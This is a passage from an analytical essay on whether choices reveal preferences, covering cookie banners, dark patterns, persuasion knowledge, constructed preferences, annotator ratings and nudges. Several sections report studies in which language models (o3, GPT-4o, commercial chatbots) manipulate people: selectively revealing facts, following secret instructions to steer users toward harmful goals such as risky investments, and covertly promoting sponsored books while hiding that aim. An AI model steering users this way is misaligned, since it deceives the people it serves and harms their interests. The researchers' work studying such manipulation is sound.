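Farronato and colleagues treat choices on the neutral banner, corrected for these mistaken beliefs, as people's true preferences. This is a better benchmark than most because people made real choices on thousands of websites. But the economist Ginger Jin (2026), discussing the study at a conference, asked whether people accept cookies because they see a benefit or because they fear that rejecting them will make the website less convenient. If that fear is mistaken, accepting reflects a false belief that the correction does not cover.

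People's explanations partly support her. When participants described why they had accepted cookies, 39% mentioned trust in the website and 18% wanted it to work properly. Another 22% said that accepting was easier, although rejecting also took one click on the neutral banner. Perhaps they were thinking of the other banners, or had learned from years of obstructive banners that accepting is the quickest way to reach the page.

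"Accept all" also covers several types of cookie. Among people who chose particular types, 83% allowed those that remember preferences and make a site work, but only 7% allowed those for advertising. Only 3% of users made such choices on the neutral banner, and they are probably more selective than average. Still, someone who accepts everything may want a working website and put up with the advertising cookies.

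Lasting values predicted these choices poorly. People who said they valued privacy highly were only seven percentage points more likely to reject all cookies. They might care about privacy but think little is at stake on a shopping site. Even so, an observer could not learn from their clicks how much they value privacy.

The participants had also agreed to let researchers monitor their browsing, so they may be unusually relaxed about sharing data. A revised version, Lin's *Designing Consent* (2026), reports a follow-up survey that found similar privacy attitudes among the original participants, a separate American sample and a European one. This reduces the concern, but people who answer surveys for researchers may also be relaxed about sharing data.

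### What a click costs

To estimate how much the designs matter to users, Farronato and colleagues fitted a model that resembles the Bradley–Terry formula for annotators' choices. Leaving out the small effects of order and colour, a user's odds of accepting all cookies instead of rejecting them all are

odds of accepting = exp(θ − c)

Here θ is how much the user values accepting over rejecting, and c is the inconvenience of going through the settings menu when "accept all" is hidden there. If the button is visible, c is zero. The model sorts users into three types. "Acceptors" make up 45% of users and have a θ of 2.66, "discerners" make up 37% and have a θ of 1.21, and "rejectors" make up 18% and have a θ of −4.96.

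With both buttons visible, an acceptor's odds of accepting are exp(2.66), or about 14 to 1. Hiding "accept all" lowers the log odds by c, which is 2.90 for an acceptor. The odds fall to exp(−0.24), or about 0.8 to 1, so an acceptor becomes slightly more likely to reject than accept. Going through the menu takes about four extra seconds. If that is enough to reverse the choice, most acceptors can't care much about cookies on any one website. Their responses can therefore depart from their preferences often without making them much worse off each time.

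The model converts these quantities into dollars using the time a click takes and the value of each participant's time, based on their income. The next table shows the estimated benefit to a user per week. Only differences between rows are meaningful because the model does not fix a zero point, so percentage gains such as the 150% Jin quotes for browser-level choice are hard to interpret.

| Policy | Average | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
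|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reject all" hidden, closing means accepting (usual US practice) | $2.03 | $2.69 | −$2.63 | $3.43 |
| Neutral banner, closing means rejecting (EU norm) | $2.58 | $2.66 | $0.91 | $3.28 |
| Neutral banner, closing means accepting | $2.65 | $2.92 | −$0.12 | $3.63 |
| The same, and users know what closing means | $2.89 | $3.10 | $0.60 | $3.73 |
| One choice in the browser for all websites | $6.63 | $6.94 | $5.03 | $7.01 |

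Replacing the manipulative banner with a neutral one that has the same default is worth about 60 cents a week to the average user, but $2.51 to a rejector. Manipulation mostly harms a minority whose preferences differ from the default, which averages largely hide. Users would gain the most from no longer being asked on every site. Even discerners, who like to choose site by site, would be better off making one choice and saving the time. In the survey, 62% of participants said they would prefer a browser-level tool, which no record of their responses to banners could have revealed. The exact amounts depend on the assumption that a banner's burden is proportional to the time it takes, which leaves out annoyance.

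### Persuasion in conversation

A cookie banner can do little to change what people want, but a persuader in a conversation can give reasons, choose which facts to mention and appeal to different values. A changed answer in a conversation may therefore reflect a changed preference.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to measure each person's preferences separately. In their third experiment, people first answered survey questions about outcomes, such as whether they wanted AI development to speed up or slow down. The researchers used the answers to rank three policy proposals for each person. Each person, knowing only some of the proposals' effects, then chatted with a persuader who knew all of them and wanted a particular proposal to win.

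By design, this proposal was not the best fit for the person's survey answers at the start, and would not be the best fit if they had all the facts. Someone who stuck to their survey answers would choose it only if the persuader revealed some facts and held back others. The persuaders were either people or o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. Some could see the survey answers.

| Persuader | Success without seeing the survey answers | Success when seeing them |
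|---|---|---|
| Human | 37% of 57 games | 54% of 48 games |
| o3 | 43% of 23 games | 94% of 18 games |

Moore and colleagues also worked out what perfectly consistent choosers with the same survey answers would have done after the same conversations. With these choosers, human persuaders would have won 4% of their games instead of 45%, and o3 would have won 12% instead of 66%. The researchers infer that the persuaders probably changed how people weighed the outcomes, and so what they wanted.

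Their second experiment casts doubt on this. People played a role with assigned values and could earn a bonus for choosing well by those values, so persuaders had much less scope to change what people wanted. Yet the gap between actual and predicted success was almost as large, at 34 points for human persuaders and 49 for o3, compared with 41 and 54 in the third experiment. So most of the gap must have another explanation. One possibility is that people cooperated when two proposals seemed equally good to them, whereas the consistent chooser always kept its first choice in a tie.

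Departing from the benchmark sometimes left people better off. Measured by the assigned values, their choices in the second experiment were better than the consistent chooser's in 19% of games and never worse. Sometimes the persuader's proposal was better than the person's first choice.

The survey was a poor measure of preference. Before any persuasion, people's first choices matched the ranking from their survey answers in only 146 of 370 completed games, or 39%. Random picks among the three proposals would have matched about 33% of the time. The mismatch was partly due to the difficulty of the task, since even people with assigned values initially chose the right proposal only half the time. The researchers excluded the games that didn't match, but many of the people who remained may have matched by luck. If those people chose at random again after the conversation, they would pick the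 persuader's proposal a third of the time, which is not far below the success rates of 37% and 43%. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for o3's 94% success rate, even though o3 had only 18 games.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied more everyday conversations. In the experiment, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for advice on a subject such as loneliness or investing. In some conversations, the model had secret instructions to steer the person towards a harmful goal, such as relying more on AI or making risky investments. In others, the hidden goal was beneficial, and in control conversations there was no hidden goal. People rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

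Ratings changed by about 16 points on average, but that figure doesn't measure the effect of manipulation because it counts changes in both directions and includes the control conversations. Some people would also have moved the slider anyway when rating a second time. The median change was close to zero. Comparing conditions is more informative. A harmful hidden goal roughly doubled the odds that someone's belief moved in the harmful direction, which would raise a 40% chance to about 57%.

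This experiment measures change from an earlier belief, not from a preference. A person who comes to think that AI can provide emotional support has changed their mind about a fact, and may or may not want that support. The earlier rating may not be more accurate than the later one, although a hidden harmful goal behind the conversation is a good reason to distrust the change. Participants gave the second rating immediately after the conversation, so we don't know whether the changes lasted.

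It is hard to correct for manipulation by reading a conversation and estimating how far it moved the person, since obvious manipulation can have no effect and subtle steering can have a large one. Shen and colleagues tested several existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasiveness, and only one score tracked the size of the change at all, with a correlation of 0.14. Language models that read the whole conversation did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual changes. But their predictions were off by 14 to 17 points on average, compared with about 16 for predicting no change for everyone.

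Users of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView post an opinion, invite others to change it, and award a "delta" to anyone who does. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, analysed exchanges on the forum from 2013 to 2015. They used a language model to label which of 19 basic values, such as achievement or concern for others, each comment supported or opposed. They measured how far the poster and the commenter disagreed on the values that both mentioned.

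Each standard deviation of disagreement across the whole conversation went with about 32% lower odds that the commenter would earn a delta, but disagreement in the opening exchange did not predict the outcome. The odds were also 8% lower for each standard deviation of distance between the values the commenter usually expressed elsewhere and the poster's. Successful commenters did not depart further than others from the values they usually expressed.

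Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh suggest that successful commenters come to emphasise values the poster already holds. If so, a delta would often be evidence of the poster's own values, even though a commenter had tried to persuade them. But the measure of agreement covers everything both people wrote, including what the poster wrote after being persuaded. A poster who concedes an argument may repeat the values behind it, so some of the agreement may result from the persuasion. Successful conversations were also longer, which gave both people more chances to mention the same values, and the analysis does not adjust for length.

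The data include no independent measure of the posters' values, only a model's inferences from what they chose to write. The delta is more informative than most of the responses in these experiments because the person who gives it knows that the other person was trying to change their mind and says publicly that the argument succeeded. That is closer to endorsement than clicking past a banner.

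## Do people notice persuasion and discount it?

People who award a delta know that the commenter was trying to change their mind, and most people who read an advertisement or talk to a salesman know that it is meant to persuade them. This awareness is the best case for taking responses at face value. Adults have met thousands of persuasion attempts. They expect a car dealer to praise his cars, so they ignore the praise, check the price and the mileage, and buy only if the car suits them. If every customer did this perfectly, pressure would not change who buys. In the shop example, a yes under the strong push would be as informative as a yes to the plain question. An analyst would then be wrong to treat the sales as weaker evidence because of the push, since the customers had already allowed for it.

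Experiments so far show that people do not notice and discount persuasion perfectly, since persuasion attempts make them more likely to say yes. But in ordinary life they might do it well enough that inferring their values from their responses leads to only small errors. To do that, they have to notice the attempt, judge roughly how much it is swaying them, and be able to choose differently.

### The persuasion knowledge model

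The standard account of how people handle persuasion comes from *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, by the marketing researchers Friestad and Wright (1994). They objected that earlier theories had ignored what ordinary people know about persuasion. Persuasion knowledge is what people believe about persuaders' aims and tactics, which they use to cope with persuasion attempts.

In the model, an agent aims a persuasion attempt at a target. Suppose a used-car salesman tells a customer that the colour of a car suits her. He is the agent and she is the target. She brings three kinds of knowledge to the conversation. Her topic knowledge is about cars, such as which models break down and what they usually cost. Her agent knowledge is about this salesman and his firm, for instance that he earns a commission. Her persuasion knowledge includes the belief that salesmen flatter customers to make them feel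 obliged, and some idea of how to respond.

A customer may at first take a salesman's remark as friendliness. If she then recognises it as a sales tactic, she undergoes what Friestad and Wright call a change of meaning. She may also start to wonder about his other remarks, including the true ones. Acts that look nothing like selling can change meaning in the same way. For example, asking people whether they intend to do something can alter whether they do it, and the effect shrinks when people learn about it.

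Her next step is coping, which in this model means pursuing her own goals. She may want an accurate view of the car or the salesman, or just practice at dealing with salesmen. None of these goals requires her to resist. She could enjoy the compliment and buy the car she came for, or conclude that he is keen to sell and ask for a discount. Recognising a tactic can even make a seller more believable, if the customer thinks honest sellers use it.

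So the model partly supports the face-value view. If someone saw what the seller was doing and found that the offer suited her anyway, her yes is good evidence of what she wants. But persuasion knowledge consists of beliefs, which can be wrong or incomplete. The South African borrowers had plenty of topic and agent knowledge, but the photograph still affected the men, perhaps because they never thought of it as a tactic.

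### Noticing

People often know about a persuasion tactic but fail to think of it when someone uses it on them. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, propose that a customer uses her persuasion knowledge only once she infers that a salesperson may have a motive for what he is doing. Whether she infers this depends on how easily the motive comes to mind and how much attention she has to spare. The purpose of a compliment is more obvious in the middle of a negotiation than when it comes from someone who seems to have nothing to gain. A customer who is comparing prices, listening and thinking of replies also has less attention left for motives than a friend standing beside her, so the person whose response is recorded is often the one least able to notice the tactic.

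People also differ in how alert they are to manipulation. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compares people who focus on avoiding losses with people who focus on making gains. It finds no difference in how the two groups rate a brand when the manipulative intent is very obvious or when nothing points to it. When the intent is only moderately obvious, the loss-avoiding group is harder to persuade, unless something has already made the gain-focused group suspicious. An analyst who applied one correction to everybody would misjudge both groups in these moderate cases.

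Conversations with AI systems make the motive especially hard to see, because the same system answers the customer's questions and does the selling. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose one to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and others talked to a chatbot built on one of five leading models.

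In the table, the detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Readers who noticed no promotion scored zero. The last column covers a later choice between keeping the book and taking a dollar.

| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning of the sponsorship (points) |
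|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine lists them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 |
| Chatbot lists them first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

Chance alone would give 20% in the first column. Of the people who chose a sponsored book when the chatbot tried to persuade them, at most 44% would have chosen one if it had only listed those books first (26.8 out of 61.2). Yet only 22% of the people in that group reported noticing any bias. Those who noticed were usually right about which books the chatbot favoured. The chatbots that hid their aim were less persuasive, but they still led many more people to choose a sponsored book than listing those books first did, and even fewer people noticed.

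These choices mattered little to the participants. In every group, 61% to 70% preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked. People would presumably choose a car or a pension more carefully, but many of the responses that companies collect are about as trivial as these choices.

### Telling people

If people fail to discount persuasion because they don't notice it, telling them about it should help. A large literature, mostly about advertising, examines this. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis of more than 25 years of studies, found that persuasion knowledge mostly leads people to cope more actively and to think less of what the marketer did, but the results vary considerably. Another meta-analysis, by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, covers 61 papers on disclosing that someone has paid for an article or a post. Disclosure made people more likely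 to recognise the advertising and resist it, and it lowered their opinion of the brand and the source.

Persuasion knowledge may hurt a seller's reputation more than it hurts sales. A customer can decide that a salesman is a flatterer and still buy the car. In the book experiment, the labels and the warning roughly doubled the detection score but lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

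Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, conclude that researchers have shown these effects well for traditional advertising but have not explained them well enough. They want the research to cover content marketing too, where companies publish material that people read for its own sake. The best evidence that people discount persuasion therefore comes from traditional advertising, the kind they can recognise most easily.

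Regulators have so far concentrated on telling people when they are dealing with AI. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Such labels don't seem to make people discount what they read. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An OpenAI model wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some people that an expert AI had written theirs, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0) and by −1.0 points compared with the human label (−2.9 to 0.8).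 In the AI group, 95% of people believed the label. Older people, however, responded worse to the AI label than to the human one.

Other studies have found that people judge messages more harshly when told that an AI wrote them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people found arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. In another, learning that an AI had written some advice made people think its source less competent, but they were just as willing to use the advice. Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured, since people can judge a message poorly and still be influenced by it.

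A more useful disclosure states what the AI system is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers chose policies on which people had been fairly easy to persuade in an earlier experiment, and they instructed the chatbot to use facts and evidence and to hide its aim. A third of the participants saw no label, a third saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, and the rest saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

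Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with the AI label, but by only 6.3 when people could read the instructions. The AI label gave people no new information, since at least 98% of each group knew they had been talking to an AI. People who had read the instructions were more aware afterwards that the chatbot had tried to persuade them, and said they had argued back more in their own minds. This fits Friestad and Wright's model, but the researchers measured these reactions after the change in opinion, so they can't show that the reactions made the change smaller.

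It is not clear that a smaller change was better. If the chatbot's facts were true and relevant, some of the 12.6 points came from people learning something, and a person who ignores a good argument because of who made it ends up further from what she would think if she were fully informed. The disclosure appeared to reduce persuasion on all 60 policies, which could mean that people became suspicious of everything the chatbot said instead of picking out its weak arguments. However, the statistical method pulls the 60 estimates towards their average, so they look more alike than they are. The 6.3 points that remained may reflect good reasons that people accepted after scrutiny, or influence that they failed to resist.

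Suppose a disclosure worked this well in the shop and undid half the effect of the strong push in both groups of customers. The yes rates would be 87.5% and 40%, and the chance that a buyer values the product would rise from 61% to 69%, still well below the 80% the shop would get by simply asking.

### Trying to resist

A person might notice a tactic, want to resist it and still fail. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* Sceptics had responded to findings like those of the identity-protection experiment, which Strahilevitz also worked on, by arguing that motivated consumers can look after themselves.

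The researchers built a realistic imitation of a video streaming service, with real film titles and artwork. According to *Dark Patterns*, a University of Chicago Law School article about the project, more than 1,700 people took part, with the same demographic make-up as the US adult population. While signing up to test the service, participants made six privacy choices, such as whether to allow personalised advertisements or the sale of their data. The researchers told half of them to protect their privacy as much as possible and the other half to choose as they normally would. In each half, some people saw a plain interface and others saw dark patterns, which included preselected options, confusing wording, extra clicks to refuse, and nagging (repeated requests to reconsider).

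The researchers gave half the participants a goal, so they knew what those participants were trying to do, much as the interrogation researchers knew who was guilty. If a participant was told to maximise her privacy and agreed to share her data, she made a mistake.

The dark patterns remained very effective on this group. *Designed to Deceive*, the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science's account of the study, reports that trying to protect their privacy helped people somewhat but did not come close to cancelling the effect. The dark patterns also worked on men and women, rich and poor, of all ages and levels of education.

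Nagging can succeed even with someone who intends to refuse. Suppose a woman wants privacy and refuses nine times out of ten, slipping only when she is distracted. If a site asks for her consent once, there is a 10% chance she gives it. If it asks up to four times, stopping when she agrees, the chance is 34%, assuming each slip is independent of the others. Her values and alertness are the same in both cases. The company's records contain only the final yes, not the refusals before it.

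The researchers gave participants the goal of protecting their privacy, so participants may have pursued it less persistently than people who care about privacy for their own reasons. But few people signing up for a streaming service have just been reminded to protect their privacy, so the experiment would favor the face-value view more than ordinary life does. One result suggests that people also wanted privacy without being given that goal. When participants could see an option to stop the company selling their data, a large majority used it, and a substantial minority did so even when dark patterns made it harder.

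### What a refusal means

If people did discount persuasion, their refusals would be harder to interpret. A customer who says no may not want the product, or she may want it but object to how the shop is selling it.

One reason for the second kind of refusal is reactance, the resistance people put up when they feel pressed. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966. A customer may walk out on a pushy salesman to show that the decision is hers, even though she likes the car as much as before. Distrust, by contrast, can change her opinion of the car. If she catches the salesman using a trick, she may reasonably wonder what else he is hiding and conclude that the car is probably worse than it looks. Her refusal then reflects her preference, given what she now believes. But if the car is sound, her refusal still misleads anyone who wants to know whether she would value it.

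It is hard to tell from behaviour whether people are reacting against persuasion or discounting what they were told. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues asked people to choose between the book and a dollar, then revealed which books were sponsored and let them choose again. Among people whom the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share choosing the book fell by about five percentage points from roughly a third, a net loss of about one in seven. Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop as reactance. But the participants may instead have stopped trusting the chatbot's description and decided that the book was probably not very good. The book itself had not changed, so at least some of the refusals were a judgement on the chatbot. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels from the start, which suggests that many of them had not taken these in.

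People's reactions in the British experiment look more like distrust than anger. Those who read the chatbot's instructions rated it as colder and more manipulative, and argued back more, but they were not detectably angrier. They also objected more to the campaign's methods and favoured heavier penalties for it. Dark patterns can make people angry, as the aggressive version of the identity-protection offer did, so the mix of distrust and anger probably depends on how aggressive the persuader is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot. Outside an experiment, some people would have left as soon as they saw what it was for, and a campaign that counted them as opponents of its policy would be wrong about an unknown number of them.

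The shop example shows how much this can matter. The earlier calculation assumed that the strong push put off hardly anyone who valued the product. Suppose instead that many of these customers recognise the countdown timer as a trick and go elsewhere, so that only 75% of them say yes, down from 95%. Customers who don't value the product know less about it and about how shops sell it, and 60% of them still say yes. The shop then gets 65 refusals, 25 of them from people who value the product, so a refuser has a 38% chance of valuing it, compared with 11% before. Half of all customers value the product, so a refusal is now fairly weak evidence that a particular customer doesn't.

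| What happens in the shop | Yes among those who value it | Yes among the others | Chance a buyer values it | Chance a refuser values it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Strong push, no distrust | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Strong push, distrust only among those who value it | 75% | 60% | 56% | 38% |
| Strong push, distrust in both groups | 75% | 40% | 65% | 29% |

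Distrust of this kind also makes a yes weaker evidence, because it drives away buyers who wanted the product and leaves those who did not. Distrust makes a yes stronger evidence only if it reduces sales to the second group by a larger proportion than sales to the first. If the share of the first group who buy falls from 95% to 75%, the share of the second group who buy would have to fall from 60% to below about 47%. The persuasion knowledge model does not guarantee that. People who know a product well may also be the quickest to spot a trick, in which case distrust mostly drives away the customers whose agreement would have been the strongest evidence.

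In the table's third row, five fewer of the people who value the product buy it after the strong push than after the plain question. The strong push would still have the higher response rate in a test, with 135 sales to the plain question's 100.

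## What if there was no preference before the attempt?

The shop example has so far divided customers into those who value the product and those who don't. That leaves out a customer who has never thought about it. When the salesman asks whether she wants it, she has to come up with an answer, and his manner, the countdown timer and the wording of his question may all affect what she says. If the 40 people who bought because of the strong push were all like her, they had no preference for the push to override or change.

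On unfamiliar or difficult questions, people often seem to form a preference when someone asks for it, instead of recalling one they already have. Political scientists and psychologists have been collecting evidence of this since the 1960s.

### Answers without opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse analysed a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive rounds, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin flips. He estimated that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would do so.

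People's answers four years apart agreed about as well as their answers two years apart, but they should have agreed less if people had simply changed their minds. Converse found only one plausible model that fits this pattern, in which some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. The model fit almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electricity. It fit less well for other issues, and he suspected that a few people had really changed their minds about those.

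This model produces 13 in 20 only if 30% of people have a fixed opinion. The other 70% answer by coin flip, and half of them give the same answer twice. After a third round, 17.5% of all people will still be consistent by chance, in addition to the 30% with a fixed opinion. So more than a third of the people who gave the same answer all three times have no opinion.

Badly written questions could also produce unstable answers. Converse therefore looked at people who had raised an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview. He found that their answers to the same questions were much more stable, so the questions worked for people who already cared about the issue.

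Researchers now call the random answers non-attitudes. Nobody was trying to persuade the people in this survey, but a campaign could win over many of those who had no opinion, and a single poll would not distinguish them from other supporters.

### Two bets and two rankings

People can also contradict themselves within a single experiment. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), describes a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino that offered people pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

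| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 1 in 12 | 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 10 in 12 | 5 chips | +9 chips |

People first chose which of two bets they would rather play, a safe bet or a long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 88% put a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet.

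This inconsistency can cost money. Suppose a woman prefers to play the safe bet but prices it at 8 chips and the long shot at 14. If the bets are worth those prices to her, she will pay 14 chips for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet and sell that for 8. She has lost 6 chips without playing either bet, and the same trades can be repeated. Slovic reports that some people kept to this pattern even when it let the experimenters repeatedly take their money.

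People probably attend to different things when answering the two questions. Someone naming a price starts from the 79 chips and adjusts downwards too little, while someone choosing a bet pays more attention to the chance of winning. In a later study, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were harder to put a price on, such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment to discredit the finding but reproduced it. Other researchers eventually eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can therefore learn to be consistent, but this doesn't tell us which of their original rankings, if either, was the real one.

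Neither question pushed people towards either bet. But someone could make the long shot look popular by asking people for prices, or unpopular by asking them to choose.

Slovic is describing preferences among options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, houses and surgical treatments, not all preferences. Experience can also make a constructed preference stable. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, asked 84 students to compare annoying noises that differed in loudness, length and the points they earned, since few people have views about such things. Preferences stabilised fastest among students who had first practised on choices with real trade-offs. In further studies, making a choice and repeating it also helped. Stable choices are thus evidence that a customer has a preference now, but she may have formed it while a salesman was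 deciding which products to show her.

### What annotators' scores contain

Developers who train AI systems on human ratings usually assume that each rating reflects a preference. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check this assumption before deciding how to combine the ratings. They distinguish four kinds of response and illustrate them with cases in which one annotator rated the same exchange with an AI system more than once.

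| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example (scores out of 100) | Share of 44 inconsistent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the task demands a score | A friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | A judgement based on whatever stands out at the time | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | 32% |
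| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that merely repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 | 9% |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps still forming | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 | 2% |

They propose four tests for telling these apart. If an annotator's judgment of the same item changes over time, that suggests a non-attitude. If it changes when developers reword the item without changing its meaning, that suggests a constructed preference, and if it changes when they swap the order of the answers, that suggests carelessness. Inconsistent scores on different items that involve the same value could mean that the annotator has no position or an unsettled one. None of these tests detects annotators who interpret the question differently but consistently, for instance if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to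 mean comforting.

The 44 cases come from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. The AI's replies also differed in more than half of those 136, so the researchers classified only the 44 pairs in which the prompt, reply and AI model all matched.

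The classification depends heavily on judgement. The researchers couldn't think of any preference someone might have about a greeting, so they counted inconsistent scores for greetings as non-attitudes. But the annotator who gave 10, 50 and 100 may have slipped with the slider, or compared the reply with others on the screen.

The wording test used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. On three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average rating for that pair fell from 80 to 65. For a pair of questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the averages were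 almost identical at 48 and 49. Averaging over many annotators can cancel out random changes, but it can't remove a wording effect that shifts most people's ratings in the same direction.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points. Their detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by roughly half as much. In simulations that drew five annotators at a time, the majority label flipped for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these, 28 of the dataset's 150 prompts. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators flips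 only about 11%. Removing any half of the annotators would probably flip some labels, particularly where ratings are close to the dividing line.

The measure of consistency can also penalize careful annotators. An annotator counts as inconsistent if her ratings vary about as much within a topic, such as self-harm, as they do across random sets of prompts. But requests on one topic can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so an annotator who distinguishes carefully between them can look inconsistent, while one who marks everything about self-harm as dangerous looks consistent. This might explain why the consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings. A developer who removed the inconsistent ones could lose some of the most careful annotators.

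Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge several limits. One researcher decided which requests in PluriHarms were equivalent, and they had only seven pairs to analyze. In PRISM they classified only inconsistent ratings, so they can't say how many of the consistent ones were non-attitudes. They also can't observe what annotators were thinking, and a non-attitude can produce the same scores as a very unstable preference. They leave open how common the problem is in other datasets and whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

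Even so, the basic check of repeating 5% of items adds only about 5% to the cost of collecting ratings, and it shows developers which annotators give unstable scores. When annotators have no preference, a confident tone or a compliment could easily decide the score. The same may be true when chatbot users give a thumbs-up.

### Is there a true preference underneath?

If people often have no settled preference, it is harder to say that someone influenced them to choose wrongly. This problem is central to the debate about nudges, which change how options are presented to steer people's choices, without removing any options or changing their costs much. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out.

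In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote that they wanted to make people better off by their own judgement. But if people's choices already follow their preferences, a nudger needs some other set of preferences to call any of those choices mistaken. A common answer is to use the preferences a person would reveal if she reasoned without error. Economists call the search for such preferences "preference purification". Critics object that it assumes a perfectly rational chooser hidden inside each person.

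The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, largely agrees with the critics. He accepts that purification makes sense when the mistake is a false belief. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned, which is a mistake by her own preferences because she wouldn't have drunk it had she known. But Mary, a borderline diabetic, knowingly takes a second helping of chocolate mousse and regrets it the next morning. To call this a mistake by her own standards, an observer has to decide that her true preferences are the ones she has in the morning. She could instead be a food lover whose regret comes from a strict upbringing.

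A more serious objection, according to Hausman, is that people may construct their preferences as they choose. If so, there may be no hidden ranking to recover, and an economist who claims to purify one is inventing it. He thinks automatic enrolment works so well because many employees have no fixed preference about pension plans. They might be equally content whether or not the employer enrols them, in which case their contentment can't show which option is better for them.

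Hausman instead proposes judging choices by rules of thumb about what is usually good for people. Fruit is healthier than mousse, health is good for people, and mousse has no other benefit of general importance, so a cafeteria has a good reason to display the fruit more prominently. The rules will be wrong for some customers, so he uses them to justify nudges, which people can easily resist, and thinks the rules are a poor basis for coercion.

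This standard lets an observer call a choice flawed without claiming to know the person's hidden preferences, but it does so by setting aside the question of what she values. If fruit sales rise, the cafeteria has probably done its customers some good, but the increase doesn't show that they care about their health. The standard also requires a rule that almost no one would dispute, and it is hard to think of one for whether someone should accept cookies on a shopping site or prefer one chatbot's poem to another's.

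### When nudges don't work

If Hausman is right about automatic enrolment, nudges should have little effect on people who already know what they want. De Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021) review the evidence in *Nudgeability* and conclude that nudges cannot get people to do something they do not want. They also find that telling people about a nudge usually doesn't weaken it, which would make sense if the people it affects have no preference to defend.

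In *The One that I Want*, Venema, Kroese and colleagues (2019) report three studies, with 505 participants in total, in which strong preferences overruled a nudge that placed the desired option in the centre. In similar research on soft drinks, people with a strong health goal took a small cup with or without the nudge, and thirsty people took a larger one despite it. A nudge therefore adds little when people already strongly favour its target, which is also the conclusion of Venema's dissertation, *Preferences as boundary condition of nudge effectiveness*.

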